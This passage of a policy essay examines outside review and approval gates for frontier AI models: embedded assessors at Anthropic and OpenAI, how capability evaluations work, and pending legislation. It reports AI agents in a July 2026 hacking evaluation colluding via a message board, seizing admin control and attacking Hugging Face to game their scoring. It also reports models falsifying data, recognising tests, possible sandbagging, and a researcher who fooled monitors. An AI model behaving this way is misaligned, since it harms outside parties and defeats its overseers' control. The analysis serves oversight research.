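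The two documents METR published on 5 November drew on far deeper access and show what it can add. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Previously, Anthropic's staff would have made the final judgment on such a question, and the public might never have heard that an informed outsider disagreed.

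However, METR published this judgement about 16 weeks after the date it concerned, so the review worked as an audit. For it to serve as a gate, Anthropic would have needed METR's opinion before using those models for its research. Later in November, the company announced its 14-day wait before using new models for research on AI capabilities. The wait addresses the same risk, but the timing alone doesn't show that METR's findings led to it.

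The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how the redactions limit what readers can verify. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to list the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know what METR thinks and roughly what is missing, but they can't check the reasoning. Being able to check it matters here because METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

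METR also doubts that release is the best time for a review. In early 2026 it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. Because agents could start a rogue deployment before anyone had proposed releasing them, METR would rather assess a whole company periodically than a single model at launch.

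Part of that evidence came from a METR researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but monitors that also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately. For this reason, METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to do the same. Someone with only a customer's access could hardly have run this test.

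### OpenAI's four pilots

Altman also promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to subvert the company's controls and whether their reasoning would give them away.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It also has a preliminary agreement to test the company's monitoring.
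- Transluce will spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing the company's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers fix problems.

These arrangements are narrower than METR's at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff can examine a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish a record of what it requested and what OpenAI declined, which should make unreasonable refusals embarrassing.

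Assessors also face limits on talking to staff. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees can tell assessors what the assessors have missed. An employee with doubts about a launch is less likely to voice them if the company has to know about the conversation.

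OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to work more closely with the assessors. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that the programme fell short of the pledge, but welcomed it because the partners were credible and OpenAI had invited them voluntarily.

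The assessors can publish their findings, within limits. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain its working conditions an essential part of the agreement.

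Transluce has accepted a more serious restriction, since it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models the public knows least about. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's September principles for outside assessors also include time to fix problems before publication. This delay is sensible for a security hole, which an attacker could exploit as soon as it became public, but it could also mean that people learn about a weakness after a launch they might have opposed.

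Under Transluce's agreement, the full, unredacted report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, which has had the power since 2024 to delay the company's launches. Transluce can also take a dispute over access or redactions directly to the committee. The committee's members may therefore learn of a serious finding from someone other than the executives who want to release the model. OpenAI's directors could not count on that when they heard about GPT-4.

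### Who pays, and who can end the arrangement

Where the terms are known, direct payment is not the main threat to independence. Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. Donors support METR, which says that AI companies have given it access and tokens, meaning free use of their models. It still depends on the companies' goodwill for the material it studies. Goodfire's position is more complicated. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, and he thinks its work for OpenAI looks a lot like contracting.

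Personal ties may be harder to remove than financial ones. Gyges (2026) answers the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with a flat no. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for financial auditors, METR would probably have to withdraw over conflicts of interest. The experiments with shared birthdays give some support to the concern about personal ties.

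Gyges wrote in September, before METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold. That disagreement is evidence that friendly evaluators can still criticize a developer, though it came with a reassuring verdict on the overall risk, so it was not the hardest test. As a precaution, OpenAI screens Transluce's staff for conflicts of interest. Its protocols for assessors also cover conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", presumably to discourage people from moving directly between developer and assessor.

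Gyges's second objection, that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it, is harder to answer. Anthropic could end METR's access after a critical report, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Doing so would hurt Anthropic's reputation, and that risk is probably enough to protect METR in ordinary disagreements. Nobody knows whether it would be enough if METR's findings threatened a very profitable release.

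### The arrangements side by side

The table compares the powers that each reviewer has on paper, along with the one the US government has used in practice.

| Arrangement | Who refers a model | Who reviews | Who decides | Are the criteria public? | Power to stop | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US review under Order 14409 | The developer, voluntarily | Federal agencies, including the NSA | Formally, the developer | No | None in the order; Commerce has used export controls | Before release |
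| EU AI Act | The developer must notify; the Commission can also act itself | The Commission or experts it appoints | The Commission | Yes, in broad terms | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Mostly after release |
| California's SB 53 | The developer must publish a report | No required reviewer | The developer | Yes, but the developer writes them | None; fines for violations | Report by release, fines afterwards |
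| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, by giving access | METR | Anthropic | Partly | None | During internal use; first findings came afterwards |
| OpenAI's pilots | OpenAI, by agreeing the scope | Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | OpenAI | Partly | None; a board committee can delay a launch | During training and internal use |

The people with the deepest access can't stop a model, while the Commission can but has to demand its information from outside. A company could solve part of this problem without a new law by promising, as the SCoPEx team did, not to go ahead until its reviewers agree. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have made such a promise about a model. The promise would be easy to break, but the assessors already working inside the company would be free to tell the public if that happened.

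## What tests of a model can tell a reviewing panel

A review panel rarely runs its own tests on a model. Its members read the developer's results, perhaps with a few pages from outside testers, and decide whether the next stage may begin. So they need to know how testers draw a verdict from a set of questions, and where that reasoning can go wrong.

### From questions to a verdict

A dangerous-capability evaluation starts from a feared outcome, such as a novice making a biological weapon. Nobody can safely test that directly, so the developer picks a skill the novice would lack and finds tasks that require it. Testers try to draw out the model's best performance, for example by giving it tools and more time. They then compare its score with a threshold, allow for error and decide what the result means for the feared outcome.

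According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. OpenAI thinks one of the main obstacles for a novice is a lack of practical laboratory skill, especially in working out why an experiment failed. One of its four tests of this skill has 322 virology questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. Each question describes a laboratory problem and lists four to ten statements. The model gets credit for a question only if it selects every true statement and no false ones.

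SecureBio had given the questions to 36 virology experts, who averaged 22.1%. The expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%, which OpenAI rounded to 31% and used as its threshold. Astra scored 55.78%, but it refused some questions because OpenAI trains its models to decline dangerous requests. Someone who got around the refusals might get the answers, so OpenAI also calculated a score that counted every refusal as correct, and got 63.11%.

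With 322 questions, chance could shift a score by about five percentage points either way, and Astra scored almost 25 points above the threshold. The threshold is less certain because it depends on how the best seven or eight of 36 people happened to score. The table shows all four tests.

| Test | Questions | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
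| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 60 | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

The result of the third test depended on how refusals were scored. The two scores differ by 16 questions, enough to move Astra from well below the threshold to well above it. SecureBio leaves refused questions out in its own testing. By that method, Astra would have scored about 86% on the remaining 44 questions, so it would still have passed the threshold, unless the refused questions were much harder than the rest.

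Astra passed three of the four tests. OpenAI rated it High as a precaution and said that laboratory studies might change the conclusion. The rating was a judgement, because a model can answer questions better than most virologists and still be of limited use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

The next level, Critical, concerns helping experts create new threats. Astra fell short of the threshold on each of OpenAI's four current tests for this level. But OpenAI called three of those thresholds difficult to set, and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. A panel should therefore put less trust in the finding that Astra hasn't reached Critical than in the finding that it has reached High.

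### Scores that rise with effort

A model may fail a task only because the testers stopped it too early. They usually limit how many tokens, or small chunks of text, the model may read and write on each task. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how much this limit affects how well models do on hacking tasks.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the longest task, in hours of skilled human work, that the best models complete 80% of the time. The estimate rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to 14 hours with 50 million. The second figure is an extrapolation, since the longest task in the set takes a person 12 hours. But more tokens clearly helped, because for around 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only when they had at least 10 million.

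If a panel had set a limit of eight hours, the same model would have passed with the small budget and failed with the large one, and the developer could have obtained the pass without falsifying anything.

The gap also seems to be growing. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks and found that newer models usually performed better at large compute budgets, where they solved harder tasks. The methods were deliberately simple, so a determined user could probably get more out of the models. In the hacking tests, the models found out whether each attempt had succeeded, which is fairly realistic because an attacker can usually tell.

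More effort doesn't always raise a model's score. On a set of difficult medical questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. A panel should therefore ask for scores at several budgets and check whether they were still rising when the testers stopped.

### Tests that models have outgrown

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, even at the lowest effort setting OpenAI tried. The score could reflect skill or memorization, because the flaws might have been in Astra's training data. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

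OpenAI's experts then had Astra attack a widely used browser, supervising it for safety but giving it no ideas. It produced a working attack in 29 hours. The experts realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to succeed against the official release. Irregular, an outside security firm, got a less alarming result. Astra solved 86 of the firm's 226 hardest practical challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but did not successfully attack any fully hardened target.

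OpenAI made the cautious choice and rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity despite Irregular's result. The two findings may differ because the tests involved different targets and amounts of effort. A panel would want to question both groups of testers, since averaging their scores would hide the disagreement.

When a model gets full marks on a test, it has clearly passed any lower threshold, but reviewers can't tell by how much, so the test can't help them decide whether the model has reached the next level. OpenAI has retired two older hacking tests for this reason and is considering retiring two of the four biology tests in the table. AISI has a similar problem with its hacking tasks, because two models released in spring 2026 succeeded almost every time on even the longest ones. Replacement tests take time to build, and at first there is little evidence to support their thresholds.

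### Three days with a model

Apollo Research, one of the groups that later placed assessors inside OpenAI, had three days to test a nearly finished Astra for deception and sabotage. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. A panel that saw only those figures would probably be very reassured.

Apollo concluded that low rates of bad behaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, partly because it had so little time. AISI also ran short of time and could not finish testing how well monitors would follow Astra through tasks with many steps.

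Reviewers learn more from a short test when it finds a problem than when it doesn't. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. These results show that the behaviour can occur and that clearer instructions greatly reduce it.

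### Models that recognise a test

Apollo's other reason for caution was that Astra often wrote in its reasoning that it might be taking a test. It did so in 41.1% of samples at a high effort setting and in 50.6% at the highest. The older GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of samples at the high setting. These counts cover only what the models wrote down, so the true rates could be higher.

A model that recognizes it is being tested might behave better because its behavior seems likely to be graded, or more recklessly because nothing around it seems real. AISI could not tell how far the second effect explained Astra's simulated attacks. OpenAI suggests treating results affected by such recognition much like results from a test whose questions were in the model's training data.

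Testers can partly check whether a model behaves better because it recognises a test. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its own past programming tasks with Astra and Sol, and its monitor flagged 34 serious cases of misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by Sol. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model had shown signs of recognising the test, the gap widened slightly. Astra's better record therefore doesn't seem to come from the tests it openly recognised, though this check can't detect recognition that a model doesn't reveal.

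A model could also hide an ability by doing badly on purpose. OpenAI instructed Astra to do this and concluded that the company probably could not reliably catch a model that tried. This is evidence of what Astra can do when told to, not that it has deliberately failed a test on its own initiative. Still, a low score from a model that can hide its abilities should reassure a panel less than the same score from an older model that can't.

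### The July 2026 evaluation

In July 2026, a test itself caused damage. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation that gives an AI agent a program with a known flaw and requires it to use that flaw to break in. The company had switched off some of the safeguards included in the versions its customers use, because those safeguards would have hidden what the models could do. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each in an isolated computing environment.

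METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed. The evaluation's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into through the intended flaw. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave one another messages on a shared internal system. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

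Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce answers that would pass. However, they believed that the scoring system would also check their method, so they tried to learn how the system worked and thought data stored on Hugging Face might hold clues. Roughly 700 agents joined an attack on the company, although they recognised that it was outside their task. By OpenAI's account, they ran commands on Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private collections of code.

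METR's understanding is that OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents were guarding against. The agents could have submitted their answers on the first day and received passing scores. Reviewers who saw only those scores would have overestimated the agents' ability to do the task as intended.

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI for METR's report and obtained about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. The investigators could not read every record, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, even though about 5% of the agents in the attack had run on that model. They found no sign that the model had lied to them but could not rule it out. OpenAI set the period and agreed the questions in advance. METR also admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting decisions. OpenAI's own report gives a similar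 account of the main events. The agents' motives are less certain, because METR inferred them from written reasoning that was often hard to interpret.

### Too late at release

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a gate placed only before release would not have covered it. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did face a release decision, but news of the government's approval came on 8 July, the day the agents set up their message board.

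OpenAI had earlier chances to stop. According to OpenAI, agents in training runs were leaving one another notes in May, and by 26 May some had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the shared system to communicate. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of that system, so they took it offline and blocked the routes they knew about. The hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days.

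The restart on 7 July was in effect a go decision, made before the leaders responsible for incident response understood why the message board mattered. An outside reviewer might also have accepted the repairs, but someone whose job was to decide whether testing could restart would have had a reason to ask what the agents had been doing for the previous two months.

Reviewers of the H5N1 papers also saw them only after the dangerous work was done. To avoid this with AI, a panel would have to review the test environment before testers removed a capable model's safeguards, and again before they restarted after a breach. Outside testers would need the same review. OpenAI has disclosed that a misconfigured environment at Irregular let models reach the public internet during tests that should have been offline. A panel that asks for more testing should also ask how the testers will contain the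 model.

### Whether a safety case would serve a panel better

A score measures a model's performance on a set of tasks, but a panel has to decide whether a whole activity is safe enough. A safety case is a structured argument that the activity is safe enough, with that claim divided into smaller claims and evidence given for each. Google DeepMind already requires safety cases for models at its critical levels, and British operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms also have to write them.

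If OpenAI had needed a safety case to continue ExploitGym in late June, the main claim would have been that the agents could not harm anyone outside the company. The supporting claims might have been that agents could not reach the internet or work together, and that staff would stop a run if they did. OpenAI already had evidence against all of these claims. No ExploitGym score would have alerted a reviewer to this evidence, but a safety case that listed no evidence for its claims might have.

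Anthropic's Risk Reports already work somewhat like this. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. A developer can revise an argument after such incidents even if the model's own scores haven't changed.

An argument can also repeat errors from an earlier assessment. Anthropic rated Claude Opus 5 as posing very low alignment risk because it judged that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which already had that rating, and showed no new worrying traits. This is reasonable if the Fable 5 rating was right, but any error in that rating carries over to Opus 5.

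A more serious objection is that the developer writes the case to get permission, so its staff have much more reason to look for evidence that supports it than for evidence against it. This happened with the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, and that the people preparing it had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway.

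A safety case can also address only the hazards its writers have thought of. Before May, few people would have listed a message board run by the agents. A safety case also depends on the same tests as a score does, so including a three-day evaluation in a diagram does not make it stronger evidence, though a long, orderly document may make it look stronger. Part-time reviewers may not read far into a document like Anthropic's 186-page report on its safeguards.

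One advantage of a fixed threshold over a safety case is that a developer can't improve its position by writing more persuasively. The experiments on managers suggest that this matters when people badly want to continue. A panel could use a threshold to decide when the developer must stop and a safety case to decide whether it may resume. The reviewers would need the raw test results as well as the argument, and someone outside the company should be paid to look for evidence the company left out.

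## Where gates could stand in AI development, with a worked calculation

A gate before release would have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, but an earlier one might have prevented it. However, reviewers know less about a model the earlier they step in, and a company can ignore them at any stage unless they control something it needs.

### Four places for a gate

| Gate | What reviewers know | What they can still undo | What a stop costs |
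|---|---|---|---|
| Before a large training run | The plan, the previous model's results and the company's security | Everything, since the model doesn't exist yet | Delay, and processors that sit idle or do other work |
| During the run | Test results from saved snapshots | The rest of the run, but not a theft of the weights | Delay, plus the money already spent if the run never resumes |
| Before internal deployment | Test results from the finished model | Employees' access to the model | Slower research with the previous model |
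| Before release | All of that, plus experience from internal use | Customers' access, but not copies of downloaded weights | Lost sales, perhaps to a competitor |

Before training, reviewers can only estimate a model's abilities from its predecessor and the size of the planned run, and they would often be wrong. They can assess the company's precautions much more reliably, including whether thieves could copy the weights and whether agents in training could reach the internet. The first gate is therefore more useful for checking these precautions than for predicting the model's abilities.

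Staff can stop a training run partway through and resume from a snapshot, so a pause need not waste the work already done. OpenAI paused and restarted some of its reinforcement learning in August 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a two-part commentary on Amodei's November plan, reports that the company also paused training its most capable models in September. However, reassuring results go out of date quickly, because a model that lacks a dangerous ability halfway through the run may have it by the end. Reviewers would have to repeat their assessments as training continued.

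Internal deployment matters more as AI does more of the research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025, but code volume is a poor measure of progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. A company can quickly withdraw a model from its researchers, but it can't easily find and remove everything the model has contributed to its successor.

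Reviewers know the most about a model at the time of release, but they can still miss things. Sexton (2026) writes in *Check Before Launch* that the government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 in June after another company found a way around its safeguards and told officials. A release gate therefore needs a way to recall a model. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026) describes a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems. This would work for a model on the developer's own computers but not for weights that other people have downloaded.

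The order of spending also works against a late gate. In Cooper's poker game, players see more cards before they make larger bets. AI developers make one of their largest investments, the training run, before they have most of the evidence. By the time the best evidence arrives, they have spent the money and want to earn it back.

If lawmakers could add only one gate, the best place would probably be before internal deployment. At that point, testers have a finished model, no customer relies on it, and the developer hasn't started using it to build the next one. That gate would come too late to prevent accidents during training and testing, so someone would need to check the precautions before each of those stages begins.

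### Who controls the next stage

The SPICE gate was binding because the funder controlled the next payment. If the research councils had paid out the whole grant in 2010, the panel's "pass pending" would have been only advisory.

An AI company usually funds its next stage with money from investors and customers, and its own staff carry it out. Outsiders who want to enforce a gate therefore need a substitute for withholding a grant, and there are several candidates.

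A licence is the most direct gate. If the law forbids training or releasing a model without one, the requirement applies no matter who funds the work. But licensing needs legislation and an agency that can tell which models deserve a licence.

Control of market access is narrower. The European Commission can already take a model off the European market, which is a serious threat to a company with many customers there but much less of one to a company that uses its best model only for its own research.

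A gate could also stand earlier, at the supply of computing power. A developer that rents processors needs its supplier's cooperation for every large run, so governments could bar suppliers from serving any developer that had not passed the gate. A developer that already owns its processors would be harder to stop. Some of the largest suppliers own shares in AI developers, which gives them a reason to seek exceptions to such a rule.

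Governments could also refuse to buy from companies that skip review. That would influence a developer that depended on public contracts, but Anthropic has kept releasing models despite its dispute with the Defense Department. Insurers could refuse to cover a launch that no outsider had reviewed. That would matter only if a law or a major customer required the insurance, and no insurer could pay for the worst outcomes.

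Liability makes a developer pay for harm after it happens, so it affects the decision at the gate only if the developer expects to be caught and can afford the damages. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that companies should remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI regulation. Amodei also rejects relying on liability alone, and Mowshowitz agrees on both points. After a catastrophe, the company may be bankrupt and unable to compensate the victims, who may not be alive to sue.

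### What a gate is worth

A calculation shows how these benefits and drawbacks interact. Suppose 1,000 models reach a gate and 5% of them are unacceptable, meaning that reviewers with perfect knowledge would stop them. The gate stops 80% of the unacceptable models and 10% of the acceptable ones. These figures are invented because nobody knows the real ones.

| | Stopped | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
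| Unacceptable | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Acceptable | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Among the 865 models that pass, 10 are unacceptable, so the risk falls from 5% to about 1.2%. But 95 of the 135 models that the gate stops, or about 70%, were acceptable. A developer could correctly complain that most refusals are mistakes, even though the gate stops four-fifths of the unacceptable models. Both can be true because acceptable models greatly outnumber unacceptable ones.

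To decide whether the gate is worthwhile, let H be the average harm avoided by stopping an unacceptable model, D the cost of wrongly stopping an acceptable one, and C the cost of a review. For each model reviewed, the chance of a correct stop is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, and the chance of a wrongful stop is 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095. The gate pays if

0.04H > 0.095D + C.

Suppose a wrongful stop costs $100 million in delay and a review costs $5 million. The right-hand side is then $14.5 million, and the gate is worth its cost if the average harm exceeds about $360 million. If only one model in 1,000 is unacceptable, the harm has to exceed about $19 billion. People who agree on all the costs may therefore still disagree about gates, only because they differ on how often a dangerous model turns up.

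The calculation also depends on who pays for the harm. If the average harm is $1 billion, the gate saves the public $40 million per review at a cost of $14.5 million. A developer that expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm would expect to save only $4 million and would decide against the gate. Stronger liability would bring the developer's saving closer to the public's.

The 5% share of unacceptable models isn't fixed either. Developers who expect a review may fix an unacceptable model beforehand or never submit it. If this reduces the share to 1%, the same gate stops 8 unacceptable models and 99 acceptable ones. More than 92% of its stops are then wrongful, so the gate would look worse because it had succeeded in deterring unacceptable submissions.

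### What a second gate adds

If the 865 passed models go through a second gate with the same error rates, and its errors are independent of the first gate's, it catches 8 of the 10 remaining unacceptable models. The risk that a model passing both gates is unacceptable falls to about 0.26%. The second gate also wrongly stops about 86 acceptable models, so the two gates together stop 19% of all acceptable models.

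The second gate is harder to justify because fewer dangerous models are left to catch. Averaged over all the models at the start, it is worth adding if 0.008H exceeds 0.0855D + 0.865C. With the same costs as before, the average harm now has to exceed about $1.6 billion. A model that could help cause a pandemic could easily do that much harm, but most other failures are unlikely to.

The doubtful assumption is that the two panels make errors independently. Suppose both read the same test results, and 5 of the 10 unacceptable models that the first panel missed look harmless in those results. The second panel then misses these 5 and catches 4 of the others, leaving 6 unacceptable models instead of 2. If the panels share all their evidence and apply the same standard, the second catches nothing and the money spent on its reviews is wasted.

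Two AI gates could easily depend on the same evidence. If both panels used the developer's evaluations, a model that hid an ability from the testers would pass both gates. The second panel would do better with separate evidence, such as records of how the model behaved during internal use.

### Amodei's plan

Amodei has called for mandatory gates at more and more stages. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Outsiders would test every model above a certain amount of computing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release, but only because of those risks.

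Under the November plan, companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models. The government could block training and internal use as well as releases. Parekh calls this close to a "license to train" and thinks it is the plan's most far-reaching idea.

Under the plan, a company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which Amodei says could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026).

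A 60-day wait can delay later progress by more than 60 days because the company goes without each new model's help during the wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by about four months, and that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The delay is limited because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The two estimates broadly agree, but they are not fully independent because both come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress.

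By either estimate, the wait is much shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped slower development might provide. It could still give testers, who had three days with Astra in Apollo's case, enough time to do their work.

### Third Way and the bills in Congress

Sexton's *Check Before Launch*, written for the centrist think tank Third Way, argues that companies can walk away from voluntary testing at any time, and that no model should reach the public without passing a mandatory review. Defenders of critical infrastructure would get access first. Any decision to block or release a model would be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible.

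Sexton considers two kinds of reviewer. CAISI, the government's testing centre, has clear authority and easier access to classified information, but agencies can be slow, and a president could interfere. Private auditors licensed by the government would be further from the White House, but the developers would pay them, which could lead them to give approval without real scrutiny. CAISI would have to support either system. Its budget is $15 million a year, and Sexton wants at least $100 million.

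*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals that Congress had by early December. All three would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department oversee testing, and would let the government block dangerous models.

- The MONITOR Act comes closest to licensing, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Private verification organisations would do the testing.
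- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external deployment. The government could also limit how fast a company's models improve.
- The revised FRONTIER Act relies on private verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards.

Sexton had criticised an earlier version of FRONTIER for never requiring anyone to decide before release whether to block a model. Under that version, a verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk had 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model, even during development. A model could therefore proceed unless the Secretary suspended it, whereas at a gate it would wait until someone had approved it.

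The SAFE AI Act is still a draft. It would include civil penalties and let states adopt stronger rules, according to Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. By contrast, a Senate draft that Stan described in September would have overridden state AI laws and let Washington block models (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

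### Coordinated pausing

A company that stops alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, says that companies and countries are under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing all frontier AI development.

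Alaga and Schuett (2023) proposed one way to do this in *Coordinated Pausing*. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain work, and the other developers hear about it and pause related work too. They all study the problem and resume once they have adequate safeguards.

The scheme could rest on public pressure, an agreement between companies, a shared auditor or the law. In the calculation, the scheme reduces D for the company that stops, because its rivals can't use the pause to overtake it. But it lets one company's test result halt its competitors, who would want to check that result carefully. Alaga and Schuett warn that an agreement between competitors to stop work could break antitrust law, so a scheme required by law may be the safest for the companies.

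Parekh reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have also called in an essay for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would raise these limits as they proved their safeguards. The essay describes no role for governments and doesn't say how, or by whom, the limits would be enforced against a developer that disagreed.

### The case against mandatory gates

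Delay is the most obvious drawback. Sexton notes that the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act, whereas developers release new models every few months. Each wrongful stop also keeps a useful model from the people it would have helped, and they rarely know what they missed. A fixed deadline for reviewers would limit delay, but someone has to choose what happens when it passes. If the model goes ahead automatically, an understaffed agency will approve models it hasn't examined.

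New laws are also slow to take effect. Most of the SAFE AI Act would apply after 18 months, although its emergency powers would apply almost immediately. If METR is right about Anthropic's current speed, Anthropic would make as much progress in those 18 months as it would have made in about three years at the old rate.

A second objection is that large companies would shape the rules to suit themselves, since they can afford a compliance department that a small competitor can't. The original FRONTIER Act tried to address this by varying its requirements with developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That protects start-ups, but a small company with a very capable model may be as dangerous as a large one, so it would make more sense to base the gate itself on the model's capability.

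Amodei runs a company that could gain from rules its competitors find harder to meet, so his plan deserves close examination. Lifland thinks the plan doesn't go far enough, but he supports its testing requirements and the government's power to block models. The SAFE AI Act also contains several similar ideas, so the "chilly reception" outside Anthropic that Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* seems too sweeping a description.

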